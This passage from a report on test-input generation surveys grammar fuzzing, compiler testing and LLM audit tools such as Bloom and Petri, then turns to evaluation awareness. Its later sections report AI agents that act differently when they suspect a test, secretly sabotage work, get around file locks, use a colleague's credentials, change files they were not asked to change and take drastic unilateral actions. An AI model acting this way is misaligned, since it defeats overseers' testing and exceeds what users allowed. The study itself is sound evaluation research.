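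One method generates uncommon inputs by replacing w, the number of times each grammar option appears in a sample, with 1/w and rescaling the results to sum to one. If three options appear 90, 9 and 1 times, their probabilities change from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 1%, 10% and 89%. If some options never appear in the sample, they take all the probability. The inputs remain valid because they follow the grammar.

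Soremekun and colleagues tested 20 Java programs that read JSON, JavaScript or CSS files. For each format, they learned the probabilities from only five GitHub files, then generated 100,000 common and 100,000 uncommon inputs. For comparison, they ran the programs on 10,853 real files from GitHub.

The real files caused 15 different exceptions (errors that interrupt a program). The common and uncommon inputs caused nine each, or 14 different exceptions between them. Eight of those 14 never occurred with the real files. Three of the eight came only from common inputs, four only from uncommon ones and one from both.

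"Common" inputs can still be unrealistic. In the program json-flattener, 30% of the common inputs triggered one exception that none of the 8,853 real JSON files triggered. The grammar reproduces how often each element appears, but not the order of elements or how often they repeat. Some of the common JSON inputs had parse trees (diagrams of how the rules build up a file) more than 2,800 levels deep.

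Soremekun and colleagues also learned probabilities for the grammar's options from files that had caused failures, using at most five files for each exception. Inputs generated with these probabilities reproduced all 15 exceptions, whereas choosing evenly among the options reproduced none. On average, 18% of the generated inputs caused the targeted exception, compared with 6% of the real files. But a few high rates, including two of 100%, account for most of that average. The median was 0.7%, and eight of the 15 exceptions were rarer in the generated inputs than in the real files. Those eight may depend on details of order and context that the grammar does not capture.

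### Learning from past bugs

Two projects have used old compiler failures to choose settings for Csmith, the C program generator in the swarm-testing experiments. In *History-Guided Configuration Diversification for Compiler Test-Program Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues describe HiCOND, which learns a range for each of Csmith's 71 options. Most options set the probability that Csmith includes a particular feature when it can.

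Chen and colleagues first generated 20,000 programs with Csmith's default settings and ran them through an old compiler, GCC 4.3.0. About 4,000 of them revealed a bug. For each option, HiCOND compares how often the feature it controls appeared in failing and passing programs, then sets a range that starts at the default value and extends by the difference. If the default is 50%, and the feature appeared at 58% of opportunities in failing programs and 52% in passing ones, the range is 50% to 56%. HiCOND then searches within these ranges for settings that produce programs as different from one another as possible.

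They tested five other compiler versions for ten days with each method. The table shows the number of distinct bugs.

| Compiler | HiCOND | Default settings | Swarm testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 4.4.0 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| GCC 4.6.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| LLVM 2.6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| LLVM 6.0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 28 | 21 |

HiCOND's learned ranges made the biggest difference to the number of bugs found. When Chen and colleagues let HiCOND search from 0 to 100% for every option, it found only 10 bugs. When they kept the learned ranges but chose settings within them at random, it found 29. A variant of swarm testing that gave each option a random value between 0 and 100% found 20.

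In Chen and colleagues' comparison, swarm testing did worse than the default settings, although Groce and colleagues had found the opposite. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues set each option to either 0 or 100%, so a feature appeared at every opportunity or never. In the original experiments, a feature allowed by the coin toss was still optional at each step. Swarm testing still found 12 bugs that no other method found, so testing with the learned ranges missed some failures.

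Ranges learned from old bugs can also go out of date. In *Configuring Test Generators using Bug Reports*, Rabin and Alipour (2021) tried HiCOND's settings on GCC 4.8.2 and found no crashes or miscompilations (compiled programs that give wrong results). They could not learn new ranges for that version because Csmith's default settings no longer produced any such failures.

K-Config uses reported failures to choose settings for generating tests. It takes 5,960 programs from GCC's bug reports and test suite, counts how often each one uses 32 language features, and groups similar programs into 134 clusters. The average of each cluster becomes a setting. If a feature's average is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, that setting allows the feature in 70% of tests. Because programs with similar features stay together, K-Config keeps some of the dependence between features that swarm testing loses by using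 a separate coin toss for each feature.

The next table shows how many of 10,000 generated programs GCC miscompiled, averaged over three runs.

| GCC version | Default | Swarm testing | HiCOND | K-Config |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3.0 | 16 | 55 | 16 | 68 |
| 4.8.2 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 73 |
| 9.1.0 | 0 | 69 | not tested | 95 |
| Development version, September 2019 | 0 | 70 | not tested | 96 |

K-Config produced more miscompilations than swarm testing in every version, but it did not find more distinct bugs in GCC 4.8.2, the only version for which Rabin and Alipour counted them. Each method found seven, four of which both methods found.

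Giving larger clusters more tests cut the number of miscompilations found by more than half. The paper suggests that developers had already fixed the problems behind the most commonly reported combinations. Frequency in past reports is therefore a poor guide to where the remaining bugs are. The original programs from the reports also reached more of GCC's code than any of the generated tests did, despite being fewer, so Csmith's options can't reproduce everything that made those programs useful.

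### Staying within a generative model

Images have no convenient list of parameters or grammar, so a tester can instead train a generative model on real images and test only with images that the model can produce. Rahn and colleagues took a similar approach to text when they trained their query generator on public chats.

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the other turns such numbers back into an image. The researchers attach the second network to the front of the system under test and search over the latent variables instead of the pixels.

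Researchers tested an image classifier for clothing against 20 rules, such as that any image classed as a sneaker must score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. They searched five times for a violation of each rule. The best search method succeeded in 85 of the 100 attempts when it could change the pixels freely, and in 71 when it had to use a generative model. The violating images looked like random noise when found without the generative model, but many of those found with it resembled shoes or trousers.

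For a network that steers a drone, the unrestricted search found violations of all ten rules in every run. It found violations of six rules when it used a variational autoencoder, and of two when it used another kind of generative model. The missing violations may have been unrealistic, but a generative model can also leave out real scenes that would have caused a failure.

Toledo and colleagues also varied how far each latent variable could move from zero. With eight latent variables, 25 of 100 searches found violations at a limit of 0.25, and 95 did at a limit of 1.25. The realism score fell from 0.80 to 0.68 between those limits but rose above 0.75 again at the widest limit. The score came from a second autoencoder trained on the same images, which may share the first one's blind spots.

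Limiting every latent variable to a range that looks moderate for one can exclude nearly everything the autoencoder would normally generate. Its training pushes each of the eight variables towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If they follow that curve independently, all eight fall within 0.25 of zero only about twice in a million draws, and within 1.25 about 15% of the time.

In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) used a generative model to produce images with known labels. They collected 1,000 failures for each of two classifiers, first by sampling randomly from the generative model and then by searching for images on which the classifier was uncertain. People then removed images that were unrealistic or had the wrong label.

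| Classifier and method | Images generated | Time | Valid failures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random sampling | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Digits, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Clothing, random sampling | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Clothing, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

The search needed far fewer images but took longer, because measuring the classifier's uncertainty is slow. It also produced fewer valid failures, even though its score included a penalty for moving away from typical latent values. For digits, random sampling found a valid failure about every half second, and the search found one about every 3.5 seconds. Even with random sampling, about a third of the failures were invalid. For two harder sets of images, the generators could not reliably produce realistic inputs.

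### Widening ranges step by step

A tester who doesn't know how wide a range should be can start with a narrow one and expand it. OpenAI did this in 2019 when training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using a method called automatic domain randomisation. The hand trained in simulation, starting with a single value for each parameter, such as the size of the cube. The training program regularly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and drew values for the others from their own ranges. It widened that parameter's range slightly if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly. The real hand later solved fully scrambled cubes in 20% of attempts.

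OpenAI used the method to train a system, but it can also test a finished one. The support bot's tester could start with emails of 50 to 200 words and raise the upper limit by 100 words at a time until the bot fails on more than 1% of emails at the limit. If that happens at 900 words, the tester can then count how many customers write emails that long, instead of having to decide in advance which lengths are realistic.

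Testing a parameter at the edges of its range works best when failures become steadily more common towards the extremes. If the bot fails only on emails of 430 to 460 words, tests at 400 and 500 words will miss the problem. Drawing the other parameters from their full current ranges helps to reveal failures that occur only when two parameters have unusual values at once, but only if the tester runs enough tests at each edge.

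### Adding noise or asking other AI systems

One of the Alignment Research Center's two rough ideas for building wider distributions that include realistic catastrophic inputs is to add noise to the training distribution. With enough noise, every possible input has the same probability, so the distribution includes any catastrophic inputs that exist.

A distribution can include an input that testers have no realistic chance of finding by sampling. Suppose the noise replaces each word of a 100-word email with probability 1%, choosing the new word uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a dangerous email differs from a training email in five particular words, the chance of producing it from that email is about one in 10^34.

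The Center itself objects that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may be highly unrealistic and represent few of those that would occur in practice. But it adds that making a system safer on random inputs might still make it safer in real use.

The other idea is to have AI systems modify training inputs or write catastrophic inputs from scratch. Such a system turns random noise into inputs, so it also defines a distribution. Its inputs may be more realistic than random noise, but they depend on what it knows and can write, and the system being tested may know more. The Center therefore hopes to develop estimates that use everything the tested system knows about its future inputs.

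### Whether an unrealistic failure is worth fixing

Byun and colleagues call failures on unrealistic images false alarms for normal operation, but accept that such images may be useful if someone is trying to attack the system. Toledo and colleagues go further and treat a network's behaviour as undefined outside the kind of data it was trained for. On that view, a clothing classifier that calls random noise a sneaker has made no mistake, because there is no right answer.

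Compilers are different because the language standard defines the right answer for every valid program that avoids undefined behaviour. If a compiler gives the wrong result for a strange program from Csmith, it has a bug, even if no programmer would write that program. The same bug may also affect ordinary programs. A chatbot falls somewhere in between because people can type anything, including nonsense, but a bad reply to nonsense may harm nobody.

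UN Regulation 157 counts a collision against the system only if it was both foreseeable and preventable. If a car cuts in so closely that even an attentive driver could not avoid a collision, the scenario may be realistic, but the collision does not reveal a fault in the system. A tester who considers only realism would spend time on such collisions.

When a failure looks unrealistic, the tester can move its parameters back towards ordinary values one at a time and see whether the failure persists. Suppose the bot invents a policy in reply to a 5,000-word email that mentions 12 products and switches language twice. If the bot still invents a policy when the email has 200 words, one product and one language, the strange features were irrelevant and the failure matters to customers. If it stops when the email uses only one language, the tester knows to look for language switching in real emails.

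The answer also depends on how much harm the failure could do. If a model invents a refund policy only in response to an absurd email, the failure can probably wait. The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. For failures of that kind, even a doubtful example deserves investigation. But retraining a model on unrealistic examples risks teaching it unintended habits, as happened with the chunks of training data that Murray and colleagues studied.

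## Generated scenarios that a model can recognise as tests

A generator only has to write an email to test a chatbot's reply to it. Testing an agent that searches files, runs commands and talks to a customer over many turns is harder, because the generator must also write the customer's messages, supply the result of each command and keep the story consistent. Testers now often use a second language model to do this.

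### Bloom's four stages

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of test conversations. Suppose a tester describes the behaviour as "the assistant invents company policies". Bloom then works in four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a language model reads the description and any example conversations. It writes a fuller account of what counts as the behaviour and how it might arise.
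2. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the tools available and the system prompt (the standing instructions for the model under test). One might involve a customer who loses access to an account after changing phones.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the customer and makes up the results of any tools the bot uses. The conversation ends when the bot shows the behaviour or reaches a maximum number of turns.
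4. In the judgment stage, a judge model reads the transcript, the full record of the conversation, and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. This is the rate for a tester who keeps trying to produce the behaviour, which most customers don't do.

A configuration file, called the seed in Bloom, fixes the description, the examples, the model that plays each role, the length of the conversations and other options. Two runs from the same file can still produce different scenarios, and the same scenario can unfold differently because the rollout model adapts to the bot's replies. The file is therefore a setting θ, and the conversations it can produce make up the member D_θ.

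The "diversity" option sets the fraction of scenarios that are distinct rather than variations on another. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations comes from ten base scenarios and four variations on each. If a base scenario and its variations tend to pass or fail together, with correlation ρ, the 50 results give about as much information as 50/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones, or about 17 when ρ is 0.5.

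Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and varied widely for those in between. We would expect this pattern from any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. For a pass-or-fail result, the variance of a single run is p(θ)·(1 − p(θ)), which is zero when p(θ) is 0 or 1 and largest when it is one half.

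For their benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviours. The three sets usually gave similar rates, so the configuration gives repeatable results, but a different configuration can give very different ones. In one test, they kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that ran the conversations. The target model was instructed to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. It scored about one point higher than the same model without those instructions when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about six points higher when the other models ran them. They advise testers always to report a Bloom figure with its configuration.

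### Petri's seeds as settings

Bloom measures a behaviour that the tester has already chosen. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, explores more broadly. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation.

In Petri, a seed is a short set of instructions, such as a request to test whether a chatbot flatters a user having a manic episode. An auditor model reads the seed, invents the user, writes the system prompt and converses with the target, which is the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and an audit lasts up to 30 turns by default.

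A seed, together with the choice of auditor and the turn limit, defines a distribution of transcripts. Let u_i be the auditor's i-th contribution (a user's message or the result of a tool), a_i the target's response and h_i everything that came before. The probability of a transcript t is then

Pr(t | θ, M) = Π A_θ(u_i | h_i)·M(a_i | h_i, u_i),

where A_θ gives the auditor's probabilities, M gives the target's, and the product runs over all turns. The member failure rate p(θ) is the total probability of the transcripts that the judge counts as failures.

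The inputs an auditor generates depend on how the system under test responds, unlike those from the generators for compilers and file systems. If one model asks the customer a question and another answers at once, the auditor's next messages will differ, so two models tested with the same seed receive different inputs.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, which creates several branches. If each branch has a 5% chance of failure, independently of the others, an audit with eight branches has a 34% chance of containing at least one failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the result on the last branch, whether the behaviour occurred on any branch, and the average over branches.

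Their scenarios, built on Petri at the UK AI Security Institute, also have explicit parameters. The target works as a research assistant in an AI company, and each scenario combines four factors: the aim of the research, the method, whether the research threatens to change or replace the target, and whether the target works alone or with a user. Changing one factor at a time showed that refusals by two Claude models depended mainly on the aim of the research. Removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference.

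Petri's own seeds have no such structure, so an average over them is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds, each run once with each of two auditors. Suppose ten of the seeds give a model an opportunity to lie about its work, and it lies in half of those runs and in no others. Its average rate of lying is 5/181, or 2.8%. Adding ten more seeds of the same kind would raise the rate to 10/191, or 5.2%, without any change in the model. Anthropic describes the mix of seeds as largely arbitrary and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

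### Comparing models on a tuned scenario

Searching for scenarios also creates a problem for comparisons between models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious misconduct by AI agents in simulated workplaces. They adjusted their scenarios against particular models and read the transcripts to find clear examples. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model and had a judge model classify the outcomes.

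For each rate, they give a 95% Wilson interval. With x failures in n runs, p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Failures in 20 runs | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16% |
| 5 | 11% to 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% |

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when no run fails, which wrongly implies that 20 runs without a failure prove the behaviour never occurs. The Wilson interval still has a positive width in this case. Even so, 20 runs are too few to reliably distinguish a model that fails five times from one that fails ten times.

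Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. The samples are small, and the rates also depend on which model was used to tune the scenario. Suppose model A invents policies 50% of the time in one kind of scenario and 5% of the time elsewhere, and model B has the same rates but for a different kind of scenario. A tester who tunes the scenario on A will report 50% for A and 5% for B, while tuning it on B would reverse the result. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct the comparison. To correct it, the tester would have to search separately against each model with the same effort.

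### A small internet with explicit parameters

Bloom and Petri leave most details of a scenario to a language model. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, control more of them by generating a small internet and asking an agent to answer questions from it. Their generator has several explicit parameters:

- a random seed, here a number that determines the identity and timeline of each artificial world;
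- the share of websites with low credibility, set to 43%;
- the range of credibility scores, from 0.1 to 0.4 for those sites and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the rest;
- whether a false article appears in the search results, and at what rank.

GPT-5 wrote the articles about invented organisations and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Shah and Ozgur also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching. This left 587 questions about four worlds, which together had 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each question ten times with the search engine working normally and ten times with a plausible false article at the top of the first set of results.

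| | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The human results come from a small sample of questions about one world, but they show that the questions were answerable. Although the models could search without limit, GPT-5 used its tools only slightly more with the false article (an average of 6.61 times per question) than without it (6.45).

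Because everything else stayed the same, the false article must have caused the drop in accuracy. Causes are much harder to isolate in Petri, where changing one sentence of a seed can change the whole conversation. But Shah and Ozgur tested the article only at the top rank and with one mix of websites. A tester could vary both to find when the failures begin.

### When a model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, unlike a compiler, which treats a program the same way whether a tester or a customer wrote it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Because of it, a failure rate measured in artificial scenarios may not carry over to real use, even if the scenarios cover the right situations.

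Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests. Let p_T be its failure rate in those conversations and p_R its rate in the others. The tester measures

a·p_T + (1 − a)·p_R.

The support bot might invent a policy in 20% of the conversations it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 3.8%. If it also mistakes 5% of real customers for testers, its rate with real customers in the same situation would be 19.1%.

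In this example, evaluation awareness suppresses failures, so a search that favours settings with many failures will also tend to favour more convincing scenarios. But if a model is more willing to misbehave when it believes nothing is real, the same search will favour the least convincing ones.

The effect seems to vary between models. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which an agent can pay to avoid killing animals. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 that the game was an evaluation cut its rate of killing from 19% to 10%, but had no significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models were told that the treatment of animals would affect the score, the rate fell below 1% for both. Models may therefore change their behaviour more when they know what a test measures than when they know only that they are being tested.

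Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mention a test often behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. In one scenario from the summer 2026 case studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight in which it did not. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence either way.

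Comparing runs with and without such remarks also can't isolate the effect of awareness. An extreme scenario may make a model both more suspicious and more cautious, even if the suspicion doesn't cause the caution. *HarvestBench* avoids this problem by changing what the model knows, although telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as letting it guess.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested would have made the results unreliable.

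### Measuring realism

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's answer or written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Another method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test, but models sometimes confidently label real conversations as tests.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, prefer the realism win rate. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the more realistic. After repeating this with N real transcripts d_1, …, d_N, the win rate of the test transcript t is

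W(t) = (1/N)·(number of d_j that the judge considers less realistic than t).

If the judge can't tell tests from real use, the average win rate should be about 50%, but only if the real transcripts are similar in kind to the tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, those containing harmful requests consistently had lower win rates than ordinary ones.

The win rate may also overstate what a model notices during a test, when it has no real transcript for comparison and nobody has asked it to look for clues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to pick out tests when asked as closer to an upper bound.

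### Realistic surroundings

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clues that a scenario is a test. Some come from the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or a user who writes like a language model. Others come from the task itself, such as an unusual opportunity for the model to stop its own shutdown. A tester can remove clues from the environment without changing what the scenario tests, but removing them from the task may defeat the scenario's purpose.

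Petri 2.0 targets the first kind in two ways. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include specific names and places, and to make opportunities for misconduct subtler and have them appear later. On Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both.

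Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the opportunities, which were now less obvious. The change was meant to affect only realism, but it also made a trigger rarer.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In each of the five seeds they used, the user asked the target to fix a bug in a program with a test that no correct code could pass, and told it not to change the tests. They tested whether the target would cheat, for example by rewriting the impossible test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. The real transcripts came from one researcher's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

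With 50 audits per condition, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. A sample this small could easily miss a change of ten percentage points. The judge also still identified the audit about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

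The same library raised the win rate only a little in a scenario where the target learns that it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With the original seed, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library brought it to 19.3%.

### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

More human-sounding user messages don't necessarily make a conversation more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* gave the auditor a tool for writing such messages: a large base model (one not trained as an assistant) with many real WildChat messages in its prompt. The paper tried the tool on five scenarios that tested for flattery, with ten audits of each.

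The tool raised the realism win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of the full transcripts did not improve. When the judge correctly identified an audit, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it. But it still often cited the harmful subject matter and the tidy way the story developed. When the judge mistook a real conversation for an audit, it often cited harmful subject matter but rarely a tidy story, so the structure of the conversation may be the better thing to fix.

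Simulated traffic can combine realistic speeds and realistic gaps between vehicles in unrealistic ways. Similarly, in a generated conversation with a user in crisis, each message may look real, but real users in a crisis seldom send such messages in such a neat order.

### Spending more computation on each turn

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve the whole conversation as it developed. At each turn, their method works as follows:

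1. The auditor writes four candidate actions.
2. A copy of the target model criticises each candidate, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice.
3. After each revision, another copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
4. The four surviving candidates compete in pairs until one is left, and the audit continues with that one.

They also built DISH, which runs the target inside real agent software such as Claude Code, with the usual system prompt, tools and reminders. They tested the critique method on 149 seeds and DISH on 24 seeds and rewordings about coding.

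| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique | Coding seeds, ordinary Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The target model acted as critic, selector and final judge of realism, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences. But remarks about being tested, which two other models scored, also became less common. On the coding seeds, using both methods together worked better than using either alone. Most of these models still recognised the great majority of audits as tests when asked.

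Some audits also drifted from what their seeds were meant to test, particularly for GPT-5.5. Its criticisms mentioned the seed's specific aim only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so the auditor tended to make the scene more realistic by removing the difficult part. Realism still improved on seeds where the audit did not drift.

The judge's scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly told to stand down and had nobody else to contact. The more realistic audits never set up that situation. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, complied more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work. The critique method changed the situations as well as their realism, so these changes can't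 be attributed to evaluation awareness alone.

Testers could instead use the extra computation for longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns across several branches instead of 30 turns in one. The worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than the critique method did, but was less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for the critique method on the same seeds. A tester who mainly wants examples of misconduct may do better with more turns, while one who worries that the model behaves well only in tests has more reason to use the computation to improve realism.

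### When only the task gives the test away

Souly and colleagues separated the effects of task and environment directly. They had a language model summarise each recorded session of their institute's own Claude Code use as a task, then ran these ordinary tasks through their simulated version of the software. The models under test saw a transcript of a real session and one of a simulated session, and had to say which came from an evaluation.

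The models had trouble telling the simulated environment from the real one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all of them could tell the institute's sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

When it could reason first, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught.

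A test isn't always misleading when the task makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same high-stakes request would also look like a test in real use, the model may behave the same way there. Souly and colleagues make this argument for cases where the tasks have the same distribution in testing and in use. For the support bot, the measured rate is misleading only if the bot suspects a test more often in the simulation than it would with a real customer who wrote the same thing.

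### Continuing real conversations

A tester with access to real conversations can use them as the start of a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.

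When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI's simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on this and two other measures of evaluation awareness.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

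This method samples from past use, so, like any plain sampling, it will usually miss very rare failures. Its main use is to forecast how often known failures will occur after release.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) combine real conversations with a search for particular failures. They take coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one at a natural place, and have a Petri auditor continue it towards a chosen situation. Each combination of session and situation is a setting, and the judge counts only what the target does after the cut.

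The experiment combined 100 sessions, three situations and three models, giving 900 audits. In a sample of 90 audits drawn from only ten sessions, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. In the 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was in a test, but models raised the possibility in five.

The test measured overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. The situation affected the results far more than the choice of model did:

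| Situation | Behaviour counted | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's password or token fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Uses the colleague's | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changes files anyway | 6% to 31% |
| The file that needs editing is locked | Gets around the lock | 87% to 94% |

The first rate may be too low because, in some audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, so it had no opportunity to use them. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, while the targets were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A target might notice that another model wrote the earlier replies, and Lim and Neo did not check for this.

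They then repeated the locked-file audits, adding only a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, and Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Without it, an agent could have assumed the lock was a mistake that needed fixing, so the original rates of around 90% are weak evidence of how often these models would break an explicit prohibition.

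## From failures found to failure rates in real use

A high failure rate at one setting says little about real use until the tester knows the setting's share of real inputs. To get an overall rate, the tester divides real inputs into kinds that don't overlap. If a share w_k of real inputs is of kind k, and the system fails on a proportion p_k of them, its failure rate in real use is

p_real = Σ w_k·p_k.

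Suppose the bot receives ten million emails a month and has a second weakness besides long, angry Polish emails about being logged out.

| Kind of email | Share of real emails | Failure rate | Failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, angry, Polish, about being logged out | 1 in 200,000 | 20% | 10 |
| Refund requests that mention two orders | 1 in 500 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Everything else | nearly all | 1 in 2 million | 5 |

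The total is 35 failures a month, or 3.5 per million emails. A search that ranks settings by failure rate would put the Polish emails far ahead, but the refund requests cause twice as many failures.

The last row is the hardest to fill in. If no search has isolated those failures, tests that find none give only an upper limit on their rate. If the rate were one in 100,000 instead of one in 2 million, that row would contribute 100 failures a month and outweigh the other two.

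The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that nobody can work out the shares by studying the model. Measuring a small share takes a lot of real data. Two million real emails will include about ten of the Polish kind, which gives the share to within roughly a third. If a classifier sorts the emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, someone will have to read about 2,000 false positives along with those ten.

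### Reweighting the test results

Instead of measuring each kind separately, a tester can convert the results of a whole test run into a real-use rate. Let R(x) be the probability of input x in real use and D(x) its probability in the tests. Then

p_real = Σ R(x)·C(M(x)) = Σ D(x)·[R(x)/D(x)]·C(M(x)).

The right-hand side is an average over test inputs, so the tester can estimate it from n of them:

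p̂ = (1/n)·Σ v(x_i)·C(M(x_i)), where v(x) = R(x)/D(x).

This is importance weighting, with v(x) as the weight. A failure counts for less if the tests produce the input that caused it more often than customers do.

When the tester draws the bot's 360 settings with equal probability, the bad setting comes up once in 360 emails, but customers send that kind of email only once in 200,000. Each failure therefore has a weight of 360/200,000, or 0.0018. A run of 5,400 emails finds about three failures, so the estimated failure rate in real use is 3 × 0.0018/5,400, or one in a million.

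This calculation gives the same weight to every email generated at the same setting. To weight emails individually, the tester would need the probability that a customer writes the exact words of each one, which nobody knows. O'Kelly and colleagues could weight each simulated drive separately because they had a statistical model of ordinary traffic. Weighting by setting assumes that the bot fails on generated emails as often as on real emails of the same kind.

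The method also requires D(x) to be above zero for every input that causes a failure in real use. The estimate leaves out failures on inputs the generator can't produce, and the results don't show that anything is missing.

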